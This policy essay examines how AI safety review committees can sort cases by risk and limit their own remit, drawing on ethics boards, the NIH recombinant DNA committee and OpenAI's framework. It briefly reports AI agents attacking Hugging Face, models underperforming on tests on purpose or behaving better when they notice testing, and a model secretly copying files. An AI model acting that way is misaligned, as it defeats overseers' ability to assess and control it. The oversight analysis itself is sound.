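Stanford created a second body to fill this gap. Its Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 with a grant program at the university's institute for AI. Applicants write a short statement describing the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and how they will reduce those risks. A panel of faculty from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes or a conversation. The program releases the money only after the researchers complete the process.

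Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who helped create the review, evaluated its first year in a 2021 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse, and whether datasets represented everyone fairly. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 percent felt the review had influenced the design of their project. All respondents were willing to go through it again.

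These numbers are encouraging, but the sample was small, and the margin of error for the 58 percent runs from 37 to 77 percent. The survey relied on researchers' own impressions, and a change in design isn't necessarily an improvement. Nobody has shown that the review prevented any harm, which is also true of IRBs. Every respondent was willing to return, which suggests that the process was not very burdensome, although people who have just won a grant may judge it more leniently.

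The review sets no minimum severity for the risks it covers, and "risks to society" could cover almost anything, so it seems to invite mission creep. Its separation from the IRB limits the damage. Time the panel spends on the makeup of a dataset doesn't delay drug trials, and the IRB still can't reject a study because of its politics.

OpenAI's decision on persuasion was similar in that it also moved a harm out of one process and into others. But Stanford assigned the excluded harms to a named panel that reviews each project before it starts and can delay its funding, while OpenAI relies mainly on product rules and misuse investigators. A company that wants a narrow safety committee could follow Stanford more closely by assigning the excluded harms to another group of reviewers with the authority to delay a release.

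### Slow, cumulative and unmeasured harms

Strict rules about what reviewers may consider work better for sudden harms than for gradual ones. For example, companies might hand more and more decisions to AI agents because each handover saves money, until after ten years no employee knows how to take the work back. This could become very dangerous, but no single model release would have caused it, and there would be no incident to report. OpenAI's fifth criterion includes a slow harm if it is irremediable. This one might eventually become so, but by the time reviewers could demonstrate that, it would be too late to prevent the harm.

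Stix and colleagues offer a partial solution. They grade loss of control on two scales, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A reviewer who used both could take up a moderate problem early because it was becoming difficult to reverse. But persistence is hard to predict, and almost any social change can look irreversible to someone who dislikes it.

Cumulative harm has a simpler remedy, which is to restore the words California dropped and add up the losses from a single scheme. The rule would need a firm limit on which losses count together. If a company had to add up the losses from every minor mistake a popular chatbot made in a year, the total could pass $1 billion without anything resembling a catastrophe. Requiring the losses to share a culprit or a flaw in the model would exclude most of those mistakes but still cover the telephone fraud.

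Harms that nobody can measure are the hardest to write a rule for. Requiring measurement is reasonable, because a committee without tests ends up arguing from intuition, and vague worries can multiply without limit. But the requirement also favors dangers that are easy to test. Long-range autonomy, for example, was still a research category when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tracking it might not have prevented the attack, but it would have required OpenAI to decide in advance what level of autonomy made stronger safeguards compulsory.

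## Sorting cases by risk

Even with a good scope rule, a committee may have far more cases than it can study closely. It can still cover them all if someone first sorts them by risk, so that most get a quick check and a few get nearly all of the reviewers' time. The danger is that a serious case is mistaken for a minor one and nobody looks at it again.

### Exemption and limited review

American ethics boards have sorted studies by risk for decades, and the revised Common Rule moved more studies into the lowest class. One new exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), these must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think that subjects will find them offensive or embarrassing. Playing an online game or solving puzzles in a noisy room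 can qualify. The subjects must be adults who agree beforehand, and researchers may mislead them about the study's purpose only if they have first agreed to be misled.

*Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), by the health department's advisory committee SACHRP, explains that the exemption is for research where board review would probably add little protection.

Some exempt studies get a partial check called limited review. Suppose a researcher asks nurses about their own drug use and keeps their names with the answers. The nurses could lose their jobs if the answers leaked, so a board member has to confirm that the plans for privacy and confidentiality are adequate. The reviewer doesn't have to weigh the study's risks against its benefits or apply the other usual criteria.

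The revision also ended required yearly re-review for studies that qualified for expedited review and for those that had reached data analysis, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). This should help overloaded boards, which were rushing their yearly reviews in 1998.

*An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research* (2021) reports that exemption saves much less time at the many institutions that often put exempt studies through the same process as other studies. Brigham Young University's *Exempt Review* forbids researchers to decide for themselves that a study is exempt. At the University of Oregon, staff make the decision because federal officials recommend it, according to the university's *Exempt Review Changes*.

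### Researchers who sort their own studies

Researchers know their own studies best, but they have an interest in avoiding review and may not know the regulations. Even so, HHS's *Exempt Research Determination* allows universities to give them a checklist or online form with simple yes-or-no questions. A researcher could submit the form and start work immediately, provided the procedure leads to correct decisions.

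The online tool that the federal agencies proposed in 2015 drew about 280 comments, split roughly evenly. A large majority said they couldn't properly judge a tool they hadn't seen, and some expected researchers to enter misleading answers. Others pointed out that researchers could already mislead a board in an ordinary application. The agencies dropped the proposal but said they would keep exploring the idea.

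Some universities introduced self-exemption on their own. UC Merced's *Self Exemption Determination* (2022) lets researchers exempt most surveys, interviews, classroom studies and benign experiments by completing a form. Researchers can't use the form if they are specifically recruiting children, prisoners, pregnant women or undocumented people. It also excludes research abroad, any study of suicide, self-harm or illegal behavior, and any study in which a team member has a financial interest to disclose.

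These exclusions are crude. For example, a survey about baby names would have to go to the board if it recruited pregnant women. But crude questions are hard to misunderstand, and an auditor can easily check the answers.

UC Irvine sensibly returns submitted studies that researchers could have exempted themselves, so that the work doesn't drift back to the board. The University of Michigan uses software that can issue an exemption automatically, though certain answers send the application to staff. Schrag, the historian of the boards, hoped more universities would let researchers decide whether their studies are exempt. In IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill* (2017), he called for a return to the 1980s, "when exempt meant exempt".

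### Tests of self-sorting

In *Reforming the IRB in Experimental Fashion* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, proposed a randomized trial of letting researchers sort their own studies by risk. He had worked with the university's review board on an online tool that asks, for example, whether a study involves children or anything painful, offensive or embarrassing. Researchers who answer no to every question get an exemption within minutes, and any yes sends the study to the board.

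The trial would assign applications at random to the tool or to ordinary review. Ben-Shahar planned to compare delay, cost, researchers' satisfaction, complaints, data breaches, misconduct and harm to subjects. The trial had not begun when he described it, so he had no error rates to report. The university's separate board for the biological sciences was still making the final decision on every exemption in late 2024, according to the University of Chicago (2024).

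Ben-Shahar thought hundreds or thousands of applications a year would be enough for meaningful comparisons. That is probably true for delay and cost, but not for harm, which is so rare in low-risk research that even tens of thousands of studies might not reveal a difference. A more practical measure would be how often an independent expert thinks a self-exempted study should have gone to the board. A few hundred studies would give a useful estimate.

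*Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a simpler test that ten universities completed between 2014 and 2017. Researchers entered 542 studies into an online form, and the universities' boards classified the same studies independently. The form took less than 15 minutes on average. It flagged about 30 percent of the studies for closer review because, for example, they involved children or prisoners. It flagged another 120 because the researchers seemed confused about what counted as "research" or "human subjects".

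That left 264 studies that the form fully processed, and its decision matched the board's in 81 percent of them. The article suggests that agreement might have been as high as 94 percent without two kinds of disagreement. In at least ten cases the university was stricter than federal rules required, and in up to 23 the researcher had misunderstood the exempt categories. Adjusting for the first kind is fair, but adjusting for the second is too generous, because a form that researchers misunderstand will misclassify their studies. With the first adjustment alone, agreement was about 85 percent.

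The article doesn't show whether the errors were mostly unnecessary reviews or wrongful exemptions, which matters more than how many there were. Sending a harmless survey to the board delays it by a few weeks, while exempting a dangerous study could ruin someone's life. The most important known fault risked wrongful exemptions, because the form did not properly screen for sensitive information, such as crimes or drug use, in studies that could identify people. Its designers have since added questions about these subjects.

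Boards misclassify studies too, so the form's result can match a board's decision and still be wrong. *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* compared boards' decisions on 313 approved studies with the federal decision charts. Of 60 studies the boards had treated as exempt, ten should have had a review, including four that needed a full board meeting.

### How OpenAI sorts its models

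OpenAI's 2025 framework uses automated tests for the first sorting, rather than answers from the people seeking approval. Every model the framework covers takes these tests before release. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. Testers use the model's strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because a refusal could hide an ability.

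Staff then compile the results, and anything that might affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more evidence. The extra research, which OpenAI calls a "deep dive", might involve experts trying to misuse the model, or a laboratory study of whether the model helps people with biological work.

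If a model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which describes how severe harm could happen, the protection against each route to harm, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest changes.

OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, since it can reuse those it built and tested for earlier models. This is efficient when a new model differs little from the last one, but less safe when the new model can do something the old safeguards were not designed to stop. For instance, a filter that blocks dangerous answers to chatbot users does little to contain an agent that is attacking a server.

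OpenAI adopted automated tests partly because it was releasing models more often. The tests let a small group cover every model without studying each one from scratch. If a model's scores are low, the group may recommend no further action, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model is harmless. The testers may have failed to bring out its full ability, or the model may have done badly on purpose.

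OpenAI recognizes this problem. It treats any single test's result as a lower limit on what a model can do, and it plans periodic deep dives to check the automated tests. Even so, it underestimated the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, in effect treating a serious case as a minor one.

### Sorting at Microsoft and Meta

Large companies also have to sort thousands of ordinary products and features. At Microsoft, the teams that build or sell an AI system do the first sorting. They must report a project as a "sensitive use" if it could affect people's legal position or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten their human rights. Specialists in the Office of Responsible AI then review it and advise on safeguards.

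Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of May 2024 counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. The 2023 figure is about six a week, which seems manageable for a specialist team. But Microsoft can count only the projects that employees report, so the total omits any project that a team wrongly decided wasn't sensitive.

The algorithm review boards that Hadley and colleagues studied had a similar blind spot. They judged their success by measures such as the number of approvals, the problems caught before launch, and the absence of public failures. None of these would reveal a dangerous algorithm that a board had approved too quickly and that hadn't failed yet.

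Meta has gone further with automation. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of its privacy and social risk assessments for new products and features. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, along with requirements to meet before launch. Previously, human reviewers had to approve such changes.

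Zvika Krieger, once Meta's director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Another former executive expected greater risks if Meta launched more features faster and with less scrutiny.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex ones, and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents gave some reason to doubt this, since they suggested that the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

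If nine in ten of Meta's changes are as trivial as moving a button, a quick automated check is probably all they need, and the 90 percent figure isn't alarming in itself. The danger depends on how many serious cases are in that 90 percent, and Meta has not published that number.

### AI that reads ethics applications

AI could also sort ethics applications by reading the whole proposal, so a board need not rely on the researcher's answers to a form. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe an early test in which four language models each read seven case studies. Every model found several ethical problems in each case, but the models also missed important ones. The testers concluded that AI should only assist human reviewers.

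Seven cases are far too few to estimate how often a model would misclassify a dangerous study. The test also dates from early 2025 or before, and current models would probably miss less.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose models adapted to a particular board, with access to its past decisions and local rules. These models could check applications for missing documents and contradictions before a person reads them, and show reviewers how the board treated similar studies. People would still make the final decisions.

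Checking for missing documents is a good place to start, because the model's mistakes would be easy to correct. Training a model on past decisions is riskier, because if the board disliked politically sensitive research, the model could learn to flag such research as dangerous. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also worry that board members will think less carefully if they believe the AI has already done the hard work. They call for pilot studies, which should measure this effect as well as the time saved.

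### How much misfiling is too much

In the earlier illustration, the committee had 100 hours a month, spent half an hour on each of its 45 minor cases, and found 79 percent of the serious flaws in its five grave ones. A grave case misfiled as minor would get only half an hour, and the chance of finding a serious flaw in it would fall to 5 percent.

Let m be the share of grave cases that end up in the minor class. If the hours per case stay fixed, the share of grave flaws that the committee finds is about

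0.79 × (1 − m) + 0.05 × m

| Grave cases misfiled | Grave flaws found | Same result as |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | |
| 10% | 71% | |
| 21% | 63% | Ten cases, equal time for each |
| 50% | 42% | |
| 82% | 18% | Fifty cases, equal time for each |

A committee that sorts 50 cases therefore does better than one that gives ten cases equal time, as long as it misfiles no more than about 21 percent of its grave cases. That limit would rise to about 31 percent if the committee used the hours it saved on misfiled cases to study the remaining grave ones.

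But a committee with 50 cases usually can't cut its caseload to ten. If it would otherwise give all 50 equal time, even quite poor sorting is much better, and sorting is worse only if it misclassifies more than about 82 percent of the grave cases.

Sorting too cautiously also causes a committee to miss grave flaws. Suppose the committee never misfiles a grave case but treats ten harmless ones as grave. It now has 15 cases to study closely, with only 5.5 hours for each, and finds 42 percent of the grave flaws. That is as bad as filing half of the grave cases as minor. Reviewers who fear blame will be tempted to make this mistake.

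### Random audits

A committee can use this arithmetic only if it knows how often it misfiles cases, and it won't learn that from ordinary work. A half-hour review of a misfiled case finds the flaw only about one time in twenty, so a committee could misfile many grave cases and see almost no sign of it.

Some errors come to light by other routes. The University of Wisconsin–Madison has a form that helps staff decide whether a hospital project is research or an effort to improve care. Relias Media's *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* reports that another office stopped some projects whose leaders had filled in the form wrongly. The review board's staff then looked for the question that had caused the confusion and improved the form. This is a good way to fix a form, but it can't show how many errors the other office missed. Waiting for complaints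 has the same weakness, and for catastrophic risks a complaint would come too late.

A review body can find misclassified cases by having an independent auditor check a random sample of those labelled minor. The sample has to be random because auditors who pick only suspicious cases can't tell how common errors are among the rest. Random selection also discourages cheating, since a researcher or product team can't predict which forms an auditor will check.

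Auditors have to be careful about which error rate they calculate. If the committee files one of its five grave cases as minor, and the minor class then contains 46 cases, only 2 percent of that class is misfiled, but the committee has misfiled a fifth of its grave cases. To estimate the second rate, the committee has to compare the number of grave cases in the minor class with the number it filed correctly.

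Finding such rare errors takes a fairly large sample. Over a year, a misfiling rate of 21 percent would put about 13 grave cases in a minor class of about 553. The committee would need to audit about 115 of the 553, or roughly one in five, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. An auditor only has to recognize that a case needed a closer look, not find the flaw in it. If that takes an hour per case, the audits would take about ten hours a month. Taking those hours from the grave cases would lower the share of flaws found from 79 to 74 percent, a reasonable loss in exchange for learning whether the sorting works. Using auditors from outside the committee would avoid that loss.

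A leading AI company reviews too few models for this kind of sampling. Each year, it could instead randomly choose one or two models that scored below every threshold and give them a full deep dive. OpenAI's periodic deep dives could serve this purpose, but its framework doesn't require a random choice, so the company could pick the models it least expects to cause trouble. Sampling is more practical for the security alerts that staff dismiss.

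## Limits on a board's power to widen its own remit

The body that a scope rule should restrain is often the one that interprets it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases of whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. This makes some sense because few people know the models better. But a group worried about models flattering users could decide that an update making a model chattier might be "unexpectedly capable", review it, and treat that decision as a precedent. IRBs expanded their remit in much the same way in the late 1990s, when universities read the existing rules more strictly.

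The group could also use its discretion to exclude a dangerous model, and OpenAI's leaders, who appoint the group's members, have commercial reasons to want that. A good limit should therefore make it harder to add minor subjects without making it easier to ignore serious ones.

### Amendment by a higher authority

The simplest limit is to let reviewers apply the list of harms but not add to it. OpenAI has a limit of this kind, under which the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the framework and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them.

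Reviewers who cannot amend the list that defines their remit can still widen their remit by reinterpreting the list. A company could reduce this problem by treating a model as covered for the time being when its status is unclear, and referring the general question of whether such models are covered to a higher authority. Uncertainty about coverage would then never speed up a release, and the reviewers' interpretation would not become a permanent rule by default.

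Worse, the higher authority may have bad judgment or bad incentives. Federal health officials, not local boards, extended ethics review to the social sciences in 1966. At an AI company, executives who can stop a committee from adding trivial subjects to its remit can also remove a serious one.

OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two state attorneys general partly address this by limiting what its directors may consider. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, directors making safety and security decisions must consider only the company's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. Unlike most scope rules, which exclude reasons for stopping something, this one excludes a reason for approving it. The rule is good, but outsiders can't easily tell what a director considered.

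### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

The clearest example of a review body that gave up work is the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some of these experiments, fearing that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. The NIH formed the committee that October. After a conference at Asilomar, California, the NIH issued guidelines in 1976 that banned the most worrying experiments and required precautions for the rest based on how dangerous they were.

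Evidence of safety soon accumulated. Many experiments used K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that it was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then led a test of a near-worst case. Their team put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice mostly escaped infection, and the cloned DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself. Meanwhile, laboratories were doing more and more recombinant DNA work, with no known case of illness from it.

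The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1979. Within a few years most experiments were exempt or needed attention only from a local biosafety committee. The national committee considered making the guidelines voluntary but decided in 1982 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

The committee then took on gene therapy. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had tried it on two patients abroad without his university's approval. The committee prepared to review such trials, and its members later debated each proposal in public. This expansion was justified because doctors were about to put recombinant DNA into people and no other body had much experience with it.

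As gene-therapy trials became more common, the committee gave up this work too. In 1996 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee, largely because the FDA already had to approve every trial. After objections, he kept a smaller committee. From 1997 it no longer approved trials and publicly discussed only those that raised new issues.

Two years later, Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in the gene-transfer study at the University of Pennsylvania. The committee had approved the trial in 1995 after the researchers agreed to deliver the virus into the general bloodstream instead of directly into the liver. The FDA later had them switch back to the liver, and nobody told the committee. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH discovered that researchers using the same type of virus had promptly reported to it only 39 of 691 serious adverse events.

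The 1997 change is hard to blame for Gelsinger's death, since the committee reviewed his trial while it still had its full powers. But the case shows how badly two overlapping reviewers can communicate. It also suggests that the NIH had less evidence about the safety of gene therapy than it thought when it relaxed its review.

In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, recommended that the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee review individual trials only in exceptional cases. The NIH agreed, and in 2019 it ended these reviews altogether, renamed the committee and asked its members to advise on new biotechnologies generally. The committee now covers a broader subject but places little burden on researchers, because it has no trials to approve or delay.

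### What made shrinking possible

The committee shrank only partly because of good evidence. It advised the NIH's director, who could change the guidelines after publishing a proposal and inviting comments, so its members could not keep their work simply by choosing to. Other bodies were ready to take over, with local committees handling routine experiments and the FDA handling trials. Many members were also working scientists whose own field was held back by the restrictions, whereas an IRB member rarely loses anything when a historian has to wait for approval.

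Susan Wright, a historian of science, argued in her 1994 book *Molecular Politics* that the relaxation owed much to scientists and companies who wanted to avoid regulation and relied on narrow evidence. Nobody has since traced an epidemic to experiments done under the looser rules, which suggests that the decision was right even if some of the motives were poor.

AI companies can't yet get the same kind of evidence about their newest models. If n similar cases pass without harm, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance of harm in each is below about

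3/n

If 3,000 experiments cause no harm, we can conclude that the chance of harm is below about 1 in 1,000 per experiment. After 20 frontier models without a catastrophe, we can conclude only that the chance is below about 15 percent per model. Even that estimate assumes the models are alike, but companies build each one to do things the last one couldn't.

Unlike bacteria, AI models may behave better because they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI which found that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behavior. A long series of clean test results may therefore partly reflect models' ability to recognize tests.

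The safety evidence is better for older models. If millions of people have used a model for a year without serious trouble, its developer could reasonably exempt small updates from full review, as the NIH exempted experiments with E. coli K-12. But the exemption should end if the developer gives the model a powerful new tool, just as biologists would reassess a harmless bacterium after it was given a gene for a toxin.

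### Expiry dates and deadlines

An expiry date forces someone to defend a review body's work before it continues, but renewal easily becomes routine because the people who prepare the paperwork usually want to keep the committee. Under a 1972 law, most American federal advisory committees end after two years unless the government renews them. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee lasted for 45 years under its original name, so the law did little to limit it.

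Expiry dates would probably work better for single subjects than for whole committees. For example, an AI safety committee could add emotional reliance on chatbots to its agenda for one year, then drop it unless someone could show that the reviews had found something important. The core list of catastrophic risks should not expire, because a company could then end an inconvenient check by doing nothing.

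A deadline for decisions stops reviewers from holding up a case while they think of further questions. The FDA has 30 days to object to a proposed trial of a new drug, and if it doesn't, the trial can start. The agency has longer target dates for deciding whether to approve drugs. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before these dates were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but the result is plausible, since tired reviewers facing a deadline may stop looking too soon.

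If silence counts as approval once a deadline passes, an overloaded committee will let dangerous models through. A company could use that rule for questions such as a chatbot's tone, but hold a model until the committee answers when the risks are catastrophic.

### Appeals and written reasons

Canada, unlike the United States, requires universities to let researchers appeal an ethics board's decision, yet Kevin Haggerty saw "ethics creep" there as well. Researchers may be reluctant to appeal because they will need the same board's goodwill for their next project. They also have a reason to challenge a refusal, but nobody has a similar reason to challenge an approval.

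A narrower kind of appeal would suit an AI company better. A product team could argue on appeal that a question is outside the committee's scope, but not that the committee has overestimated a danger within that scope. Any pause would stay in force during the appeal. Employees who thought the committee had wrongly declined a case should have the same right.

Requiring written reasons is a milder restraint. The Common Rule has long required a board that refuses a study to explain why. Since 2018, a board that wants yearly re-review of a study that no longer needs it must also record its reasons. The 2018 requirement is well designed because it makes whoever wants more review justify it. But they can still give a stock reason every time, such as "out of an abundance of caution", so the rule works only if somebody reads the reasons and objects to bad ones.

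California's SB 53 applies a similar idea to AI companies. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty covers removals as well as additions, so the law would now require OpenAI to publish a justification for a decision like removing persuasion from its framework. OpenAI did publish its reasons for that decision in 2025.

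### Published workloads and a second committee

A company could also publish how its review body spends its time. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, publishes some of this information. In its first annual report, it counted more than a million user appeals and 20 decisions. The board chooses which cases to hear, so a high volume of appeals does not by itself overload it.

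Case numbers can be misleading because a committee can improve them by deciding faster. The hours an AI safety committee spends on each grave case would be a more useful figure. If they fell from ten to two while the agenda grew, directors would know something was wrong. A company could publish this figure without revealing anything about its models, although reviewers could still exaggerate their hours. Random audits of minor cases would help show whether the committee was spending its time on the right cases.

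A company could also assign lesser harms to a second, junior committee, much as the NIH left routine experiments to local biosafety committees. This arrangement fails if neither committee reviews a difficult case, or if the company sends a grave danger to the junior committee because that committee is easier to ignore. Junior committee members should therefore be able to refer any case to the senior committee, which should have to respond.

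### Research on AI boards

Few researchers have studied how to design such a body. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They suggest that an ethics board could act as a kind of IRB for model releases, covering safety and ethics in general, not only the protection of research subjects. It could also advise directors, interpret the company's ethical principles or receive reports from whistleblowers.

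Of the jobs a board might be given, interpreting principles carries the greatest risk of mission creep. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a board that decides whether releasing an easily misused model would violate Google's principle "be socially beneficial". A board with that power could review nearly anything. Schuett and colleagues focus more on threats to people's lives and physical integrity than on a company's legal or reputational troubles, and that would be a sensible limit to put in a board's charter. They also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it. Their paper carefully lists options but doesn't test which ones work.

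Hadley and colleagues provide a little evidence from practice. They interviewed about half of the 35 people they contacted in 2023. Interviewees described some boards that reviewed every algorithm, others that read only the documentation, and one that reviewed a project only if its developers asked. Four of the eight boards had no settled measure of success. Boards like these would struggle to justify taking on a new subject or dropping an old one.

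Five of the boards relied on volunteers. One interviewee found it hard to get timely work from them because their main jobs came first. Larger boards sometimes divided the work among groups of three or four members. Seven of the people without a board thought one would be promising for their organization. That shows interest in review, but one round of interviews can't show whether a board's scope tends to grow.

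*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues for a binding veto over the transfer and deployment of AI research that others might use for war or repression. Reviewers could use the veto only when a case crossed a threshold set in advance, and the system would include appeals and protection against retaliation. This combination of real power and narrow scope is attractive, but some of the proposed triggers, such as "credible military integration", are vague enough to restart the argument about scope.

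The paper's mathematical model gives the idea little support. With n people or organizations in a chain of decisions, each with a probability α of coordinating, the enforceable share of responsibility is

α^(n−1)/n

Sahoo and colleagues use α = 0.95 and six actors, so the share is about 13 percent. With a veto, the share is 100 percent, but only because they assume it. They also state that IRBs have demonstrably reduced harm, although American officials have never managed to measure this.

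### Google's external council

A board can fail before its scope has time to grow. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders. The council planned to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. Thousands of employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google closed the council on April 4, before it had met.

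A scope rule would not have saved Google's council, because the dispute was about who should advise the company, not which harms they should consider. Google had chosen members whom many of its own staff would not accept, and had given them no power that might have made the fight worthwhile. Supporters of a politically mixed council could fairly argue that a board that excludes conservatives will have trouble earning the public's trust.

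The ethics board of Axon, a police-equipment company, had operated for three years when the company announced plans to put Taser-armed drones in schools. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon had not consulted the board first, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The drones were clearly within the board's subject, but the company was free to go ahead without the board.

### The objection that this helps companies avoid oversight

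A company that wants less review can complain of mission creep, calling any unwelcome question a distraction from catastrophic risk, and then do little about catastrophic risk either. This is a serious objection to limiting a board's remit, given the present state of oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies and found independent oversight largely absent. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Companies with so little oversight need more review far more urgently than they need protection from excessive review.

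Still, specialists' time is limited, even if a company has self-serving reasons for saying so. One way to test its motives is to ask where the saved hours would go. A company that wants to drop minor subjects from review should commit the same staff and time to the serious ones. If it also wants to cut staff, it is probably just weakening review.

Companies can also separate the power to stop a model from the power to add a permanent subject to the agenda. A reviewer who sees a model secretly copying files should be able to halt it immediately, whether or not file copying is on any list. Requiring every future model to take a new test for file copying can wait until a higher authority approves it.

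Rules can limit a board's agenda without weakening its power to halt a model. They can let only a higher authority change the remit, set expiry dates for added subjects, and require the board to give written reasons and publish the hours it spends. Deadlines that end in automatic approval do weaken the power to halt, as do appeals that lift a pause before anyone has decided them. A minimum severity of harm also weakens it if reviewers must prove that the harm will reach that level before they can act. Reviewers who fear blame may halt too many models, but a short pause is a far smaller burden than a new test that every later model has to pass.

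### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The four organizations that signed agreements in November have narrower assignments. The table is based on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on the work |
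|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, under agreed rules of access |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
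| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These contracts make mission creep almost impossible, but they may also keep assessors from finding dangers that OpenAI hasn't thought of. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made this criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, who could point out their blind spots, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

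Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes some useful safeguards. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and it can take disputes to the board's Safety and Security Committee. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, since the Hugging Face attack came mostly from such a model. The committee will at least receive the full report.

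A more principled way to set the scope is to start with the developer's own safety claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove those claims. This keeps the work focused and makes it hard for a company to call a question irrelevant. However, a company could avoid scrutiny of a danger by making no claim about it.

A minimum list of what assessments should cover would help prevent that. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends covering at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that restrict them, and model alignment. It also recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter, which a six-week pilot can't provide.

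### The proposed standards body

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a common standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information later reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers remain unclear (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

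The plan has the same problem as OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases, on a larger scale. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the authority would itself write the criteria for which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of the first round, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to competitors. Its founders could widen the criteria to burden a rival or narrow them to exempt themselves.

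The three companies modeled their body on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA has to file its rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that can reject them. The companies had first wanted federal oversight of their body too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

The government may yet limit a board's power to widen its own remit. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House task force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. If Congress gave it the job, that regulator could approve changes to a board's remit, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for FINRA.
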